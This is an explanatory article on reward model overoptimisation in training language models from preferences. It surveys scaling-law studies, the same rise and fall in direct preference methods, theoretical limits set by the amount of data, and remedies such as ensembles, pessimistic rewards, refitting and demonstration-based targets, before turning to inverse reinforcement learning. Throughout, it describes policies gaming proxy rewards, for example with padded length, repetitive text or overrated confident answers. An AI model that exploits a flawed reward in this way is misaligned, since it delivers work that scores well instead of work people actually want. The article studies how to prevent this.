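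They chose the best-of-N formula using only data up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, so the fit at high N was a real prediction. They couldn't find a formula that fitted the proxy reward well, though it eventually grows roughly in proportion to d. This is a problem for developers, who can see only the proxy reward outside such experiments.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for individual prompts are much less regular. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a small proxy of 12 million parameters. At N = 10 the selected answer is "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to N = 1,000 the selected answer is about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000 it is about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The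 gold model gives the pothole answer a slightly higher score than the sponge, so it makes errors too.

Practitioners see much the same pattern. *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, describes training runs that look healthy because the reward keeps climbing, while other evaluations peak and then decline. It also distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on prompts it never trained on, so checking the proxy reward on held-out prompts won't reveal the problem.

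### What moves the peak

**Reward model size.** Larger proxies gave better results after optimisation. With 90,000 training comparisons and the same policy, α and β for best-of-N changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every proxy and explain the differences by β alone, which fell as the proxies grew. Small reductions in β have a large effect in that formula. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

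**Amount of data.** More comparisons also helped, but the constants followed no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't help. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out comparisons, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes gave 0.684, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues expected larger reward models to need fewer comparisons to do clearly better than chance, but found no substantial difference. They say this result contradicts others inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their setup.

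They also suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. The evidence for this was weak. If it is true, held-out loss would give developers a quick way to estimate how far they can optimise against a reward model, though they would still need to check the answers.

**Policy size.** Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their best gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring, since a larger policy might be expected to find more of a reward model's mistakes, but they tested only two sizes.

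RLHF uses a KL penalty partly to prevent overoptimisation. Surprisingly, when Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of several strengths, they found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would. At a given divergence, the penalised policies earned more proxy reward but no more gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two.

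A KL penalty may still be useful, because stopping at the right point is valuable, but a developer has to know where that point is. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO already limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent versions, and they don't know why this seems to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty does.

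**The optimisation method.** Answers improve, and later get worse, at a much larger KL divergence under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N. Best-of-N stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. In reinforcement learning each step builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways that add to the divergence but affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows different amounts of optimisation under the two methods, and developers can't reuse one method's safe limit for the other. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward makes the methods look more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reaches a higher gold reward.

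It is uncertain how far these findings carry over to human preferences. The gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues accept that correlations between reward models might make the results unrepresentative. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy, to reflect that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. Human judgement may well be even harder to approximate than the larger model, in which case the peak would come earlier. However, Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves with WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by searching the web.

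### Methods without a separate reward model

One might hope to avoid the problem by not training a reward model at all. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy straight to the preference comparisons. It starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, π = π₀ × exp(r/β) / Z, and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

In this formula β is the KL penalty again. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the reference policy:

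−log σ(β log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))).

Training lowers this loss on the recorded comparisons, without reinforcement learning or new answers from the policy. The policy also acts as its own reward model, since the ratio of π to π₀ gives each answer an implicit reward.

DPO nevertheless shows the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested it alongside IPO and SLiC, two related methods that apply different loss functions to the same difference in implicit rewards. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each. They then measured how often GPT-4 judged each model's summaries better than those in the dataset.

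For all three methods, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. Models with a weak KL constraint often did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse as they trained on the rest. This is a practical problem because developers would normally expect a single pass over the data to be safe. They also can't rely on the usual training statistics to detect the decline. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no visible relationship between the win rate and how accurately the implicit reward predicted human preferences.

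The effect varied with the method and the size of the model. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models help but that policy size makes little difference. The results are consistent with this because the policy in a direct method also serves as the reward model, so making it larger improves both.

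Length explains part of the decline. Implicit rewards depended more heavily on summary length in smaller models and in models held closer to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction for length, which changed the win rate at each KL divergence but didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The models must therefore have been exploiting other features too.

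Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape they found for best-of-N, fitted about as well as their reinforcement learning formula. The experiments therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't determine its exact formula.

GPT-4's preferences aren't human preferences, but the pattern doesn't seem to depend on using GPT-4 as the judge. On the same summarisation task, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) used a gold reward model both to label the training comparisons and to judge the results. It fitted Gao and colleagues' curve to the win rates of several direct methods and again found overoptimisation when the constraint was weak.

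Overoptimisation also occurs in direct methods, which never use a reward model to score the policy's new answers, so it can't always come from a frozen reward model scoring increasingly strange answers. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the comparisons under-constrain the training problem, so many different policies fit them, including bad ones.

### How much optimisation the data can support

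Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If the developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, then the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so more optimisation helps only when K is smaller, and more data helps only when log M is smaller.

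The formula comes from a simple model with a large stock of possible answers, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of these answers is suitable. The developers choose M pairs of answers without any information about the rewards, then see the results of comparing the answers in each pair. The reference policy is also independent of the rewards, so its answers are average. The trained policy can depend on the comparisons in any way. Aouad and colleagues prove two upper limits on how far above average its answers can be.

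The first comes from the KL divergence. A standard inequality says that if a policy moves at most K nats from the reference policy, then for any positive number t its average gain is at most

K/t + (1/t) × log(average of exp(t × gain) under the reference policy).

Since the rewards are normally distributed, the second term is at most tσ²/2. The best choice of t then gives a limit of σ√(2K). To exceed this limit, the policy would have to give high-reward answers so often that its divergence from the reference policy exceeded K. The argument doesn't involve a proxy, so the limit applies even if the developer knows the gold reward exactly. Slow growth with the square root of K is therefore not in itself a sign of a bad reward model.

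The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. They give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others gives an average reward. Of the answers in the comparisons, about 2pM on average suit the current prompt. Even if the comparisons revealed the best of these, its reward would be the largest of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution, so the expected gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), however much the policy is optimised.

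Because of the logarithm, the limit rises slowly with extra data. If σ = 1 and p = 0.001, it is 3.26 with 100,000 comparisons and 3.90 with a million, so ten times as much data raises it by only about 20%. If p = 1, the same increase in data raises it by 9%.

Aouad and colleagues also show that developers can get close to these limits. Developers can take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking. For a new prompt, the policy randomly draws a group of suitable answers from this set, keeping the group small enough to stay within K, and picks the highest-ranked one. When M and K are large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. The gain grows in the same way when comparisons are noisy, because each answer is compared many times and the share it wins is a good guide to its rank.

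This suggests that developers should let K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the information in their comparisons unused, and Aouad and colleagues warn that a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-N, K is approximately log N − 1, so following this rule means increasing N in proportion to the number of comparisons. The rule doesn't give a specific value for K, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. With 300,000 comparisons, for example, log(pM) is 12.6 if p = 1 and 8.0 if p = 0.01.

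The theory also doesn't explain why the gold reward should fall. It sets limits on the gain, and a limit that stops rising implies a plateau. Under the theory, an ideal proxy would score each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, and training a policy to raise that score would never lower its expected gold reward. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore occur because real reward models estimate the gold reward from the comparisons less well than an ideal proxy would, or because the rewards behave differently from those the theory assumes.

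To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. They sampled 600 answers to each prompt from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Then they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy achieved at any N up to 8,192. They also tried exponential tilting, which applies the exact solution of the RLHF objective to the 8,192 sampled answers.

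Curves of the form a + b√(log M) fitted these peaks closely. For the smallest proxy with best-of-N, R² (the share of the variation that a curve explains) was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for growth in proportion to √M and 0.571 for growth in proportion to M. Across all three proxy sizes and both methods, the √(log M) curves had an R² between 0.970 and 0.992 when the labels contained no noise. Aouad and colleagues then drew noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model for the two smaller proxies. About a third of the labels were reversed, and R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963.

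The case for including the square root in the formula is less clear. For the smallest proxy, log M had an R² of 0.990 and √(log M) had an R² of 0.992, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies without noise, √(log M) predicted significantly better. The two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, but they diverge later. If both matched the results at 600 and at 300,000, a further thousandfold increase in data would add another 111% of the gain between those points under log M and 85% under √(log M), so returns to additional data diminish quickly under both formulas.

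Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covers two prompts and their largest covers 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons, and a developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less. However, the formula doesn't seem to depend on normally distributed rewards. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores for four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

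Their fit is close with 600 or more comparisons and shows no sign of the threshold near 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found. The newer base models may learn preferences from fewer examples, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The fits also cover only the height of the peak. The rule for K also needs the peak's position, which a developer would have to find with separate evaluations. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies in these experiments, since best-of-N and exponential tilting both select from answers that the reference model has already written. Reinforcement learning can produce answers that would never appear among 8,192 samples, and those may be the ones that a reward model judges least accurately. They didn't use human preferences either, and they leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

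## Can training on preferences be kept from overoptimising?

Overoptimisation can be prevented to some extent. Developers can stop training early or add a KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues found to have much the same effect. Both require separate evaluations to find where the quality of the answers peaks, and neither raises that peak. Other remedies improve the reward model or change how the policy uses its scores. In published tests, most of these delay the decline and raise the peak. Two of them, a deliberately pessimistic reward and a target score taken from demonstrations, prevented the collapse that ordinary training produced, but only in a few tasks. All the tests described here use language models of roughly 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the answers were judged by other models instead of people.

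### Distrusting uncertain rewards

A reward model gives a score but no sign of how reliable that score is. To get a rough measure of reliability, developers train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different random weights, and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. The policy can then train on the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested these options in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold model in place of human raters. Their ensembles reduced overoptimisation, although Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) note in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that simple averaging did little better than a single reward model.

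Taking the lowest score works well if the reward models make independent mistakes. If each of five such models overrates one answer in ten, all five overrate the same answer only once in 100,000. The policy would have to move about 9 nats further from the reference policy to give such answers consistently than to exploit a single model.

But suppose the raters tended to prefer confident answers, and all five models learned to reward confidence. The models would overrate the same answers, so even the lowest score would be too high, and there would be no disagreement to penalise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles still failed when every member rewarded the same spurious feature. Models that learn from the same comparisons seem especially likely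 to share such errors.

A different approach is to train one reward model to be pessimistic. Many reward models fit a given set of comparisons about equally well, and they differ mainly on answers unlike those the raters saw. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, look for one that fits the comparisons but gives low scores to the answers a policy would choose in order to exploit it. They start from an ordinary reward model and repeat two steps. First, they sample 64 answers to each prompt and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest. Then they adjust the reward model to reduce

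(average reward of the selected answers − average reward of the reference policy's answers) + β × (prediction loss on the comparisons).

In this formula, β sets how closely the reward model must fit the comparisons. Lowering a selected answer's high score increases the prediction loss when the comparisons support that score, but training can lower an unsupported score with little increase in that loss.

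Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarise Reddit posts, using PPO with each kind of reward, both with and without a KL penalty. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compare the policies' summaries with human ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
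| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward led to very bad summaries. Training on the pessimistic reward didn't, even though the policy moved far from the reference policy, so a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. But the pessimistic reward did hardly better than an ordinary reward with a KL penalty, and its advantage in best-of-N shrank from about 10 percentage points at N = 16 to under 3 at N = 128.

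It did better on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Its continuations were positive 98.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for ordinary PPO with a penalty. Both figures were measured at the end of training, so they don't rule out a higher peak earlier. The method also can't correct the raters' own mistakes, because the prediction loss trains the reward model to match their choices.

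Ono and colleagues change how the policy learns from the reward model, but not the reward model itself. Their method, SignCert-PO, builds on algorithms that sample a group of answers to each prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A small error in the reward usually only changes the size of the update, but an error that flips the advantage's sign makes the policy more likely to give a bad answer.

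SignCert-PO estimates how easily each sign could flip. The last layer of a reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of several hundred or more internal features. The smallest change to those weights that would flip an answer's sign is

Δ = |advantage| / (distance of the answer's features from the group's average features).

The method then multiplies each answer's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. With ε = 0.1, an answer with Δ = 0.5 keeps 80% of its advantage. For an answer with Δ = 0.05, the multiplier is −1, so the policy moves in the opposite direction to the one the reward model indicated.

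Ono and colleagues report that, on summarisation and chatbot tasks, the method had a higher win rate in most settings than an ensemble and several other remedies, as judged by a gold model. It takes few resources, since it needs neither extra reward models nor the original comparisons. However, it protects only against judgements that a small change to the reward model's last layer could reverse. If the reward model strongly favours length, a long, bad answer can have an advantage too large for such a change to flip its sign.

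### Keeping the reward model up to date

If reward models fail because the policy's answers come to differ from those the raters compared, an obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the new answers and retrain the reward model on them. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter reward models. In each round, they had the latest policy answer 1,000 prompts, used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to compare pairs of its answers, and trained a new reward model on the comparisons. In the most successful version, they then retrained the policy from the SFT model on the new reward.

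In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the SFT model. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, partly because it provided more data. But reward models trained only on the latest round also did much better than the first one, with no more comparisons. So the answers the comparisons cover matter, as well as the number of comparisons.

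Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds, either by averaging their scores or by taking the lowest. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging was no better than using the latest reward model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, both methods came close to the results of pooling the data.

Refitting delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth round in every version. Within each round, the reward model's and gold model's scores became more alike until the policy's answers resembled those in the comparisons, then diverged again as the policy moved further from those answers.

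Policies did worst when they continued from where the previous round had ended instead of restarting. After they overoptimised in the second round, their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the answers, which left later rounds with little to learn from. Averaging the policy's weights with those of its starting point helped, but runs that had overoptimised badly still didn't recover. A policy that has exploited a bad reward model may therefore fail to recover even when it is later trained on an accurate one. IRL may have the same problem, since it refits its reward but usually continues training the same policy.

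With real raters, each round also requires new human work. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get some of the same benefit from the original comparisons. They start from the claim that standard RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited data and training.

The claim depends on the reward model being too simple to represent human preferences exactly. Training must then trade accuracy on some answers for accuracy on others, and it favours answers that are common in the data. With unlimited comparisons of the SFT model's answers, training finds the best fit for those answers. Once the policy has changed, the best fit for its new answers is generally different, and more comparisons of the old answers don't help to find it.

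For example, suppose the best length for an answer is 200 words, but the reward model can only fit a straight line between length and reward. If the SFT model's answers are 50 to 150 words long, the best-fitting line slopes upwards, however many comparisons there are. The policy will therefore learn to write more than 200 words. A line fitted to answers of 250 to 350 words would slope downwards and push the policy back towards shorter answers. Errors like this are one way real reward models can fall short of the ideal proxy in the theory of Aouad and colleagues.

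The proposed correction is to refit the reward model to the old comparisons, giving each one the weight

π(preferred) × π(rejected) / (π₀(preferred) × π₀(rejected)),

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the SFT model. If the current policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to give each of the two answers, the comparison counts nine times. Ackermann and colleagues prove that with enough data the weighted fit approaches the best compromise for the current policy, though they don't claim that training will then reach the best policy. The weights also can't supply missing information. In the length example, the correction works only if the old data include some answers of more than 200 words.

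The weights for long answers can be enormous, so a handful of comparisons could dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of e¹⁰⁰ into about 1.1. After every 100,000 training samples, they refit the reward model and change the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of from the SFT model.

Three stages of this procedure raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on summarisation to 73.6%, from 62.9% with standard PPO. These figures are averages over three runs, judged by a gold model. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the comparisons and the judgements, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. On a chatbot task with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the improvement was smaller, from 66.1% to 69.5%.

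It is unclear how much of this comes from the weights. In a separate single-run comparison, PPO had a win rate of 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Changing only the KL penalty, with the original reward model, gave 67.5%, which is about two thirds of the improvement. This isn't surprising if the flattened weights are all close to 1. Weakening the ordinary penalty didn't do as well, so moving the reference policy seems to help by itself. The results show that the procedure gets more out of the same comparisons, but they don't show that further training would never make the answers worse.

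### Aiming for the score of a demonstration

Another way to prevent overoptimisation is to stop asking for the highest possible score. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called Reward Calibration from Demonstration. For each prompt x, the reward model scores both the policy's answer y and a demonstration y_d, and the policy maximises

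−(r(x, y) − r(x, y_d))².

This is greatest when the two scores are equal. A policy that scores higher than the demonstration is penalised as much as one that scores lower by the same amount.

In the three-answer example, suppose the demonstrations are good answers (B), with a proxy reward of 1. The new objective is 0 for B answers and −1 for both ordinary answers (A) and exploiting ones (C), so C answers no longer have an advantage. At s = 4, where ordinary optimisation reduced the mean true reward to −0.05, optimising the new objective gives a mean of 0.86. This mean keeps rising towards 1 as optimisation gets stronger.

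This result depends on the demonstrations. If they are ordinary answers, the policy learns to give ordinary answers, and the mean true reward falls from 0.10 to 0. If they are confident falsehoods that the reward model overrates, the policy shifts towards C answers. Even with good demonstrations, a bad answer that gets the same score as the demonstration isn't penalised.

Rita and colleagues first tested the method on an easily exploited reward. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to continue Wikipedia articles and rewarded it for text to which the original Llama 2 gave a high probability. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned a very high reward by writing repetitive, unnatural text. The model trained with the demonstrations' scores as targets earned an average reward within 1% of theirs, and its text was more natural than the original model's. Its reward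 stayed near the target even in texts much longer than the 320 tokens it had trained on.

They saw a similar contrast when they trained the model to write positive film reviews. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty reached nearly the maximum reward, but the judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scored the reviews close to zero for naturalness. Reward calibration avoided this and was better than SFT at making reviews positive. A carefully chosen KL penalty also worked well, so reward calibration's main practical advantage was that developers didn't have to search for the right penalty.

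The summarisation results are weaker evidence about overoptimisation, because ordinary reinforcement learning didn't overoptimise there even without a KL penalty. They do show that the calibrated policy matches the demonstrations only in the features that the developers choose to score. Its average reward was 4.17, close to the demonstrations' 4.14, but its summaries averaged 138 tokens against the demonstrations' 40. When Rita and colleagues added length as a second target, the average length fell to 39 tokens.

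The judge rated the calibrated policy's summaries above the demonstrations for success, accuracy and naturalness. So a policy can improve on its demonstrations in ways the reward doesn't measure, perhaps because the starting model was already good at them. Rita and colleagues accept that the method reproduces biases in the demonstrations' rewards, though not necessarily their style. The method also needs a demonstration for every training prompt. The demonstrations in this experiment were model-written summaries that raters had preferred with high confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with summaries that raters write themselves.

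### Adding imitation to preference training

Training the policy directly on demonstrations can also limit overoptimisation. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add an SFT loss to DPO and call the result regularised preference optimisation (RPO). To show why DPO might need the extra loss, they give an example with three possible answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The only data are one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the probability of b is zero, however the remaining probability is split between a and c. A policy that gives c, the worst answer, half the time can therefore fit the data perfectly. Adding −log π(a) to the loss makes the policy always answer a.

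The more interesting result is that this simple addition amounts to guarding against the worst plausible reward. Liu and colleagues imagine an adversary who chooses the reward r after seeing the policy. The adversary wants the policy to look bad but pays a cost for contradicting the comparisons. The policy π must do as well as possible against this choice:

max over π, min over r of { η × [average r under π − average r under the baseline − β KL(π ‖ π₀)] + prediction loss of r }.

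The baseline is a fixed source of answers, such as the preferred answers in the dataset. It is needed because comparisons show only differences in reward. The number η sets how much weight the adversary's objective puts on making the policy score badly.

Under certain conditions on the reward models, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter, so we can find the best policy for each reward first. This is the exact solution of the RLHF objective, π = π₀ × exp(r/β) / Z, and its average reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z. The adversary's problem is then to minimise

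η × [β log Z − average r under the baseline] + prediction loss of r.

As in DPO, we can replace r with β log(π/π₀) + β log Z. The two β log Z terms in the brackets cancel, and the prediction loss becomes the DPO loss. Apart from a constant, what remains is

−ηβ × (average of log π over the baseline answers) + DPO loss.

The first term is the SFT loss on the baseline answers. Training on this objective therefore has the same effect as choosing a policy that does well under a pessimistic reward, without training a reward model. Xu and colleagues based their objective on this one, but removed the KL penalty and kept an explicit reward model.

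Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of any policy that the data cover well by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. Because the method is pessimistic, the data needn't cover low-quality answers well. However, the constants in the bound are very large. If true rewards range over 5 points, the bound needs more than 20 million comparisons to guarantee anything with 95% confidence, even if every other term is as favourable as possible. The proof also assumes that some permitted reward model matches human preferences exactly. Ackermann and colleagues' argument about unlimited data requires that no such model exists, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their problem.

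The measured improvements are small. Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% of comparisons for one and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from only 150 examples, so either result could easily be due to chance. RPO also scored higher on two chatbot benchmarks, in one case by 23.3% to 21.2% and in another by 15.5% to 15.4%. Liu and colleagues' direct evidence of less overoptimisation is that the probability of the preferred answers fell less during training than under DPO. But the SFT loss raises that probability by definition, so this is weak evidence about the quality of new answers.

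How well RPO prevents overoptimisation depends on the quality of the preferred answers. A rater who chooses between two poor answers still marks one as preferred, and the SFT loss makes the policy more likely to repeat it. Developers could use better demonstrations as the baseline, provided that the comparisons cover answers like them. The SFT loss had a very low weight in these experiments (η = 0.005), which limits the harm from poor answers but presumably also the protection from good ones.

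Xu and colleagues also tested RPO, with less encouraging results. Its summaries beat human ones in 34.0% of comparisons, against 38.8% for DPO, and it also did slightly worse than DPO on film reviews. The researchers used a much smaller model and were proposing a rival method, but their tests compare many methods on the same task. On summarisation, SFT alone won 25.6% of comparisons, best-of-64 with an ordinary reward model 32.0%, PPO with a KL penalty 40.2%, and PPO with a pessimistic reward 40.8%. To show that it improves on RLHF, an IRL method therefore has to beat PPO with a well-chosen KL penalty, not just SFT.

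## How do methods that match demonstrations work?

Unlike preference comparisons, demonstrations show how often people give each kind of answer. If demonstrators write 200 words on average, a policy that averages 100 should write more and one that averages 300 should write less. Methods that match demonstrations therefore stop changing a feature of the policy's answers, such as length, once it matches the demonstrations. The policy can still go wrong in any respect that the method doesn't compare.

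### From matching averages to learning a reward

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a method for cases where people can list the features the reward depends on but can't write a formula for it. For a chatbot, the features of an answer might be its length, its number of examples and its number of spelling mistakes. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. A policy's average reward then depends only on its average features. If those averages equal the demonstrators', the policy earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

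*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes this as a game against an opponent who picks the weights that make the policy score furthest below the demonstrations. If the squares of the weights add up to at most 1, the largest possible shortfall is the distance between the two lists of averages. Reducing that distance therefore limits how far the policy can fall short under any reward of this kind.

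The guarantee fails if the true reward depends on something missing from the list. Ho and Ermon think such lists are usually too restrictive unless someone designs them very carefully. In their tests on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, feature matching produced policies that did worse than choosing actions at random.

Many different policies can also have the same averages. A policy that writes 100 words half the time and 300 words the other half has the same average length as one that always writes 200. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, picks the most random of the matching policies. For a language model, it is more natural to pick the one closest to the reference policy. This has the same form as the exact solution of the RLHF objective, π = π₀ × exp(r/β) / Z, with a weighted sum of the features as r. The method in effect assumes that the demonstrators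 themselves behave like a KL-penalised policy, and looks for the reward that makes their answers most probable. Zeng and colleagues write this as a maximum likelihood problem. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on r, the quantity to maximise is

(average r over the demonstrations) / β − log Z.

Let p(y) be the demonstrators' probability of giving answer y to a prompt, and π(y) the policy's. A small increase in the score of y changes this quantity at the rate (p(y) − π(y)) / β. Training therefore raises the scores of answers that demonstrators give more often than the policy does, and lowers the scores of answers that the policy gives more often. The scores stop changing once the two distributions agree. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights stop changing once each feature has the same average under both distributions.

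This is a game with two players. The reward player raises the average score of the demonstrations and lowers that of the policy's answers, while the policy player raises the score of its own answers without moving too far from the reference policy. RLHF has only the policy player. A preference-trained reward may score good answers one point above ordinary ones. That gap stays the same however common good answers become, so only the KL penalty limits how far the policy shifts towards them.

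Freezing a reward learned by IRL also removes the player that updates the reward. If the policy fully matches the demonstrations when the game ends, the learned reward equals β log(p/π₀) plus a constant, where p is the demonstrators' distribution, π₀ is the reference policy and β is the weight on the KL penalty. Training the reference policy on this frozen reward with the same β reproduces p, but a smaller β produces a policy that exaggerates the differences between p and π₀.

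### A discriminator as the reward

Early IRL methods had to train a policy almost from scratch after every change to the reward, which was very expensive. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, alternates small updates of the two players and uses a discriminator instead of a list of features. The discriminator D(y) estimates the probability that an answer is a demonstration, when half the answers it sees are demonstrations and half come from the policy. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round.) It learns by maximising

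average of log D over the demonstrations + average of log(1 − D) over the policy's answers.

A single answer y contributes p log D + π log(1 − D) to this sum. The contribution is greatest when p/D = π/(1 − D), so the optimal discriminator is

D(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + π(y)).

The discriminator's log-odds are ℓ(y) = log(D / (1 − D)) = log(p(y) / π(y)), so they estimate how much more often the demonstrators give an answer than the policy does. When the two distributions match, D is 0.5 and ℓ is 0 for every answer. Any reward calculated from D is then the same for all answers, so it no longer changes the policy.

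Developers can turn ℓ into a reward in several ways. Each aims to reduce a different measure of the difference between p and π, as Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, and Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, set out:

| Method | Reward | What it aims to minimise |
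|---|---|---|
| AIRL | ℓ, or log D − log(1 − D) | Reverse KL: KL(π ‖ p) |
| GAIL | log(1 + e^ℓ), or −log(1 − D) | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| FAIRL | −ℓ × e^ℓ | Forward KL: KL(p ‖ π) |

The AIRL result follows from the definition of KL divergence, since the average of log(p/π) over the policy's answers is −KL(π ‖ p). The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the sum of the KL divergences of p and π from their equal mixture, though some definitions halve this sum. Another common reward is log D. Ghasemipour and colleagues give it as GAIL's reward, but Chirra and colleagues list it separately as a heuristic variant.

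FAIRL's average reward is exactly −KL(p ‖ π), but each policy update treats the reward as fixed, so a small update can move the policy away from the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrators choose the first of two answers 60% of the time and the second 40%, while the policy chooses each half the time. The rewards are −0.22 and 0.18, so a small update favours the second answer, which the policy already gives too often.

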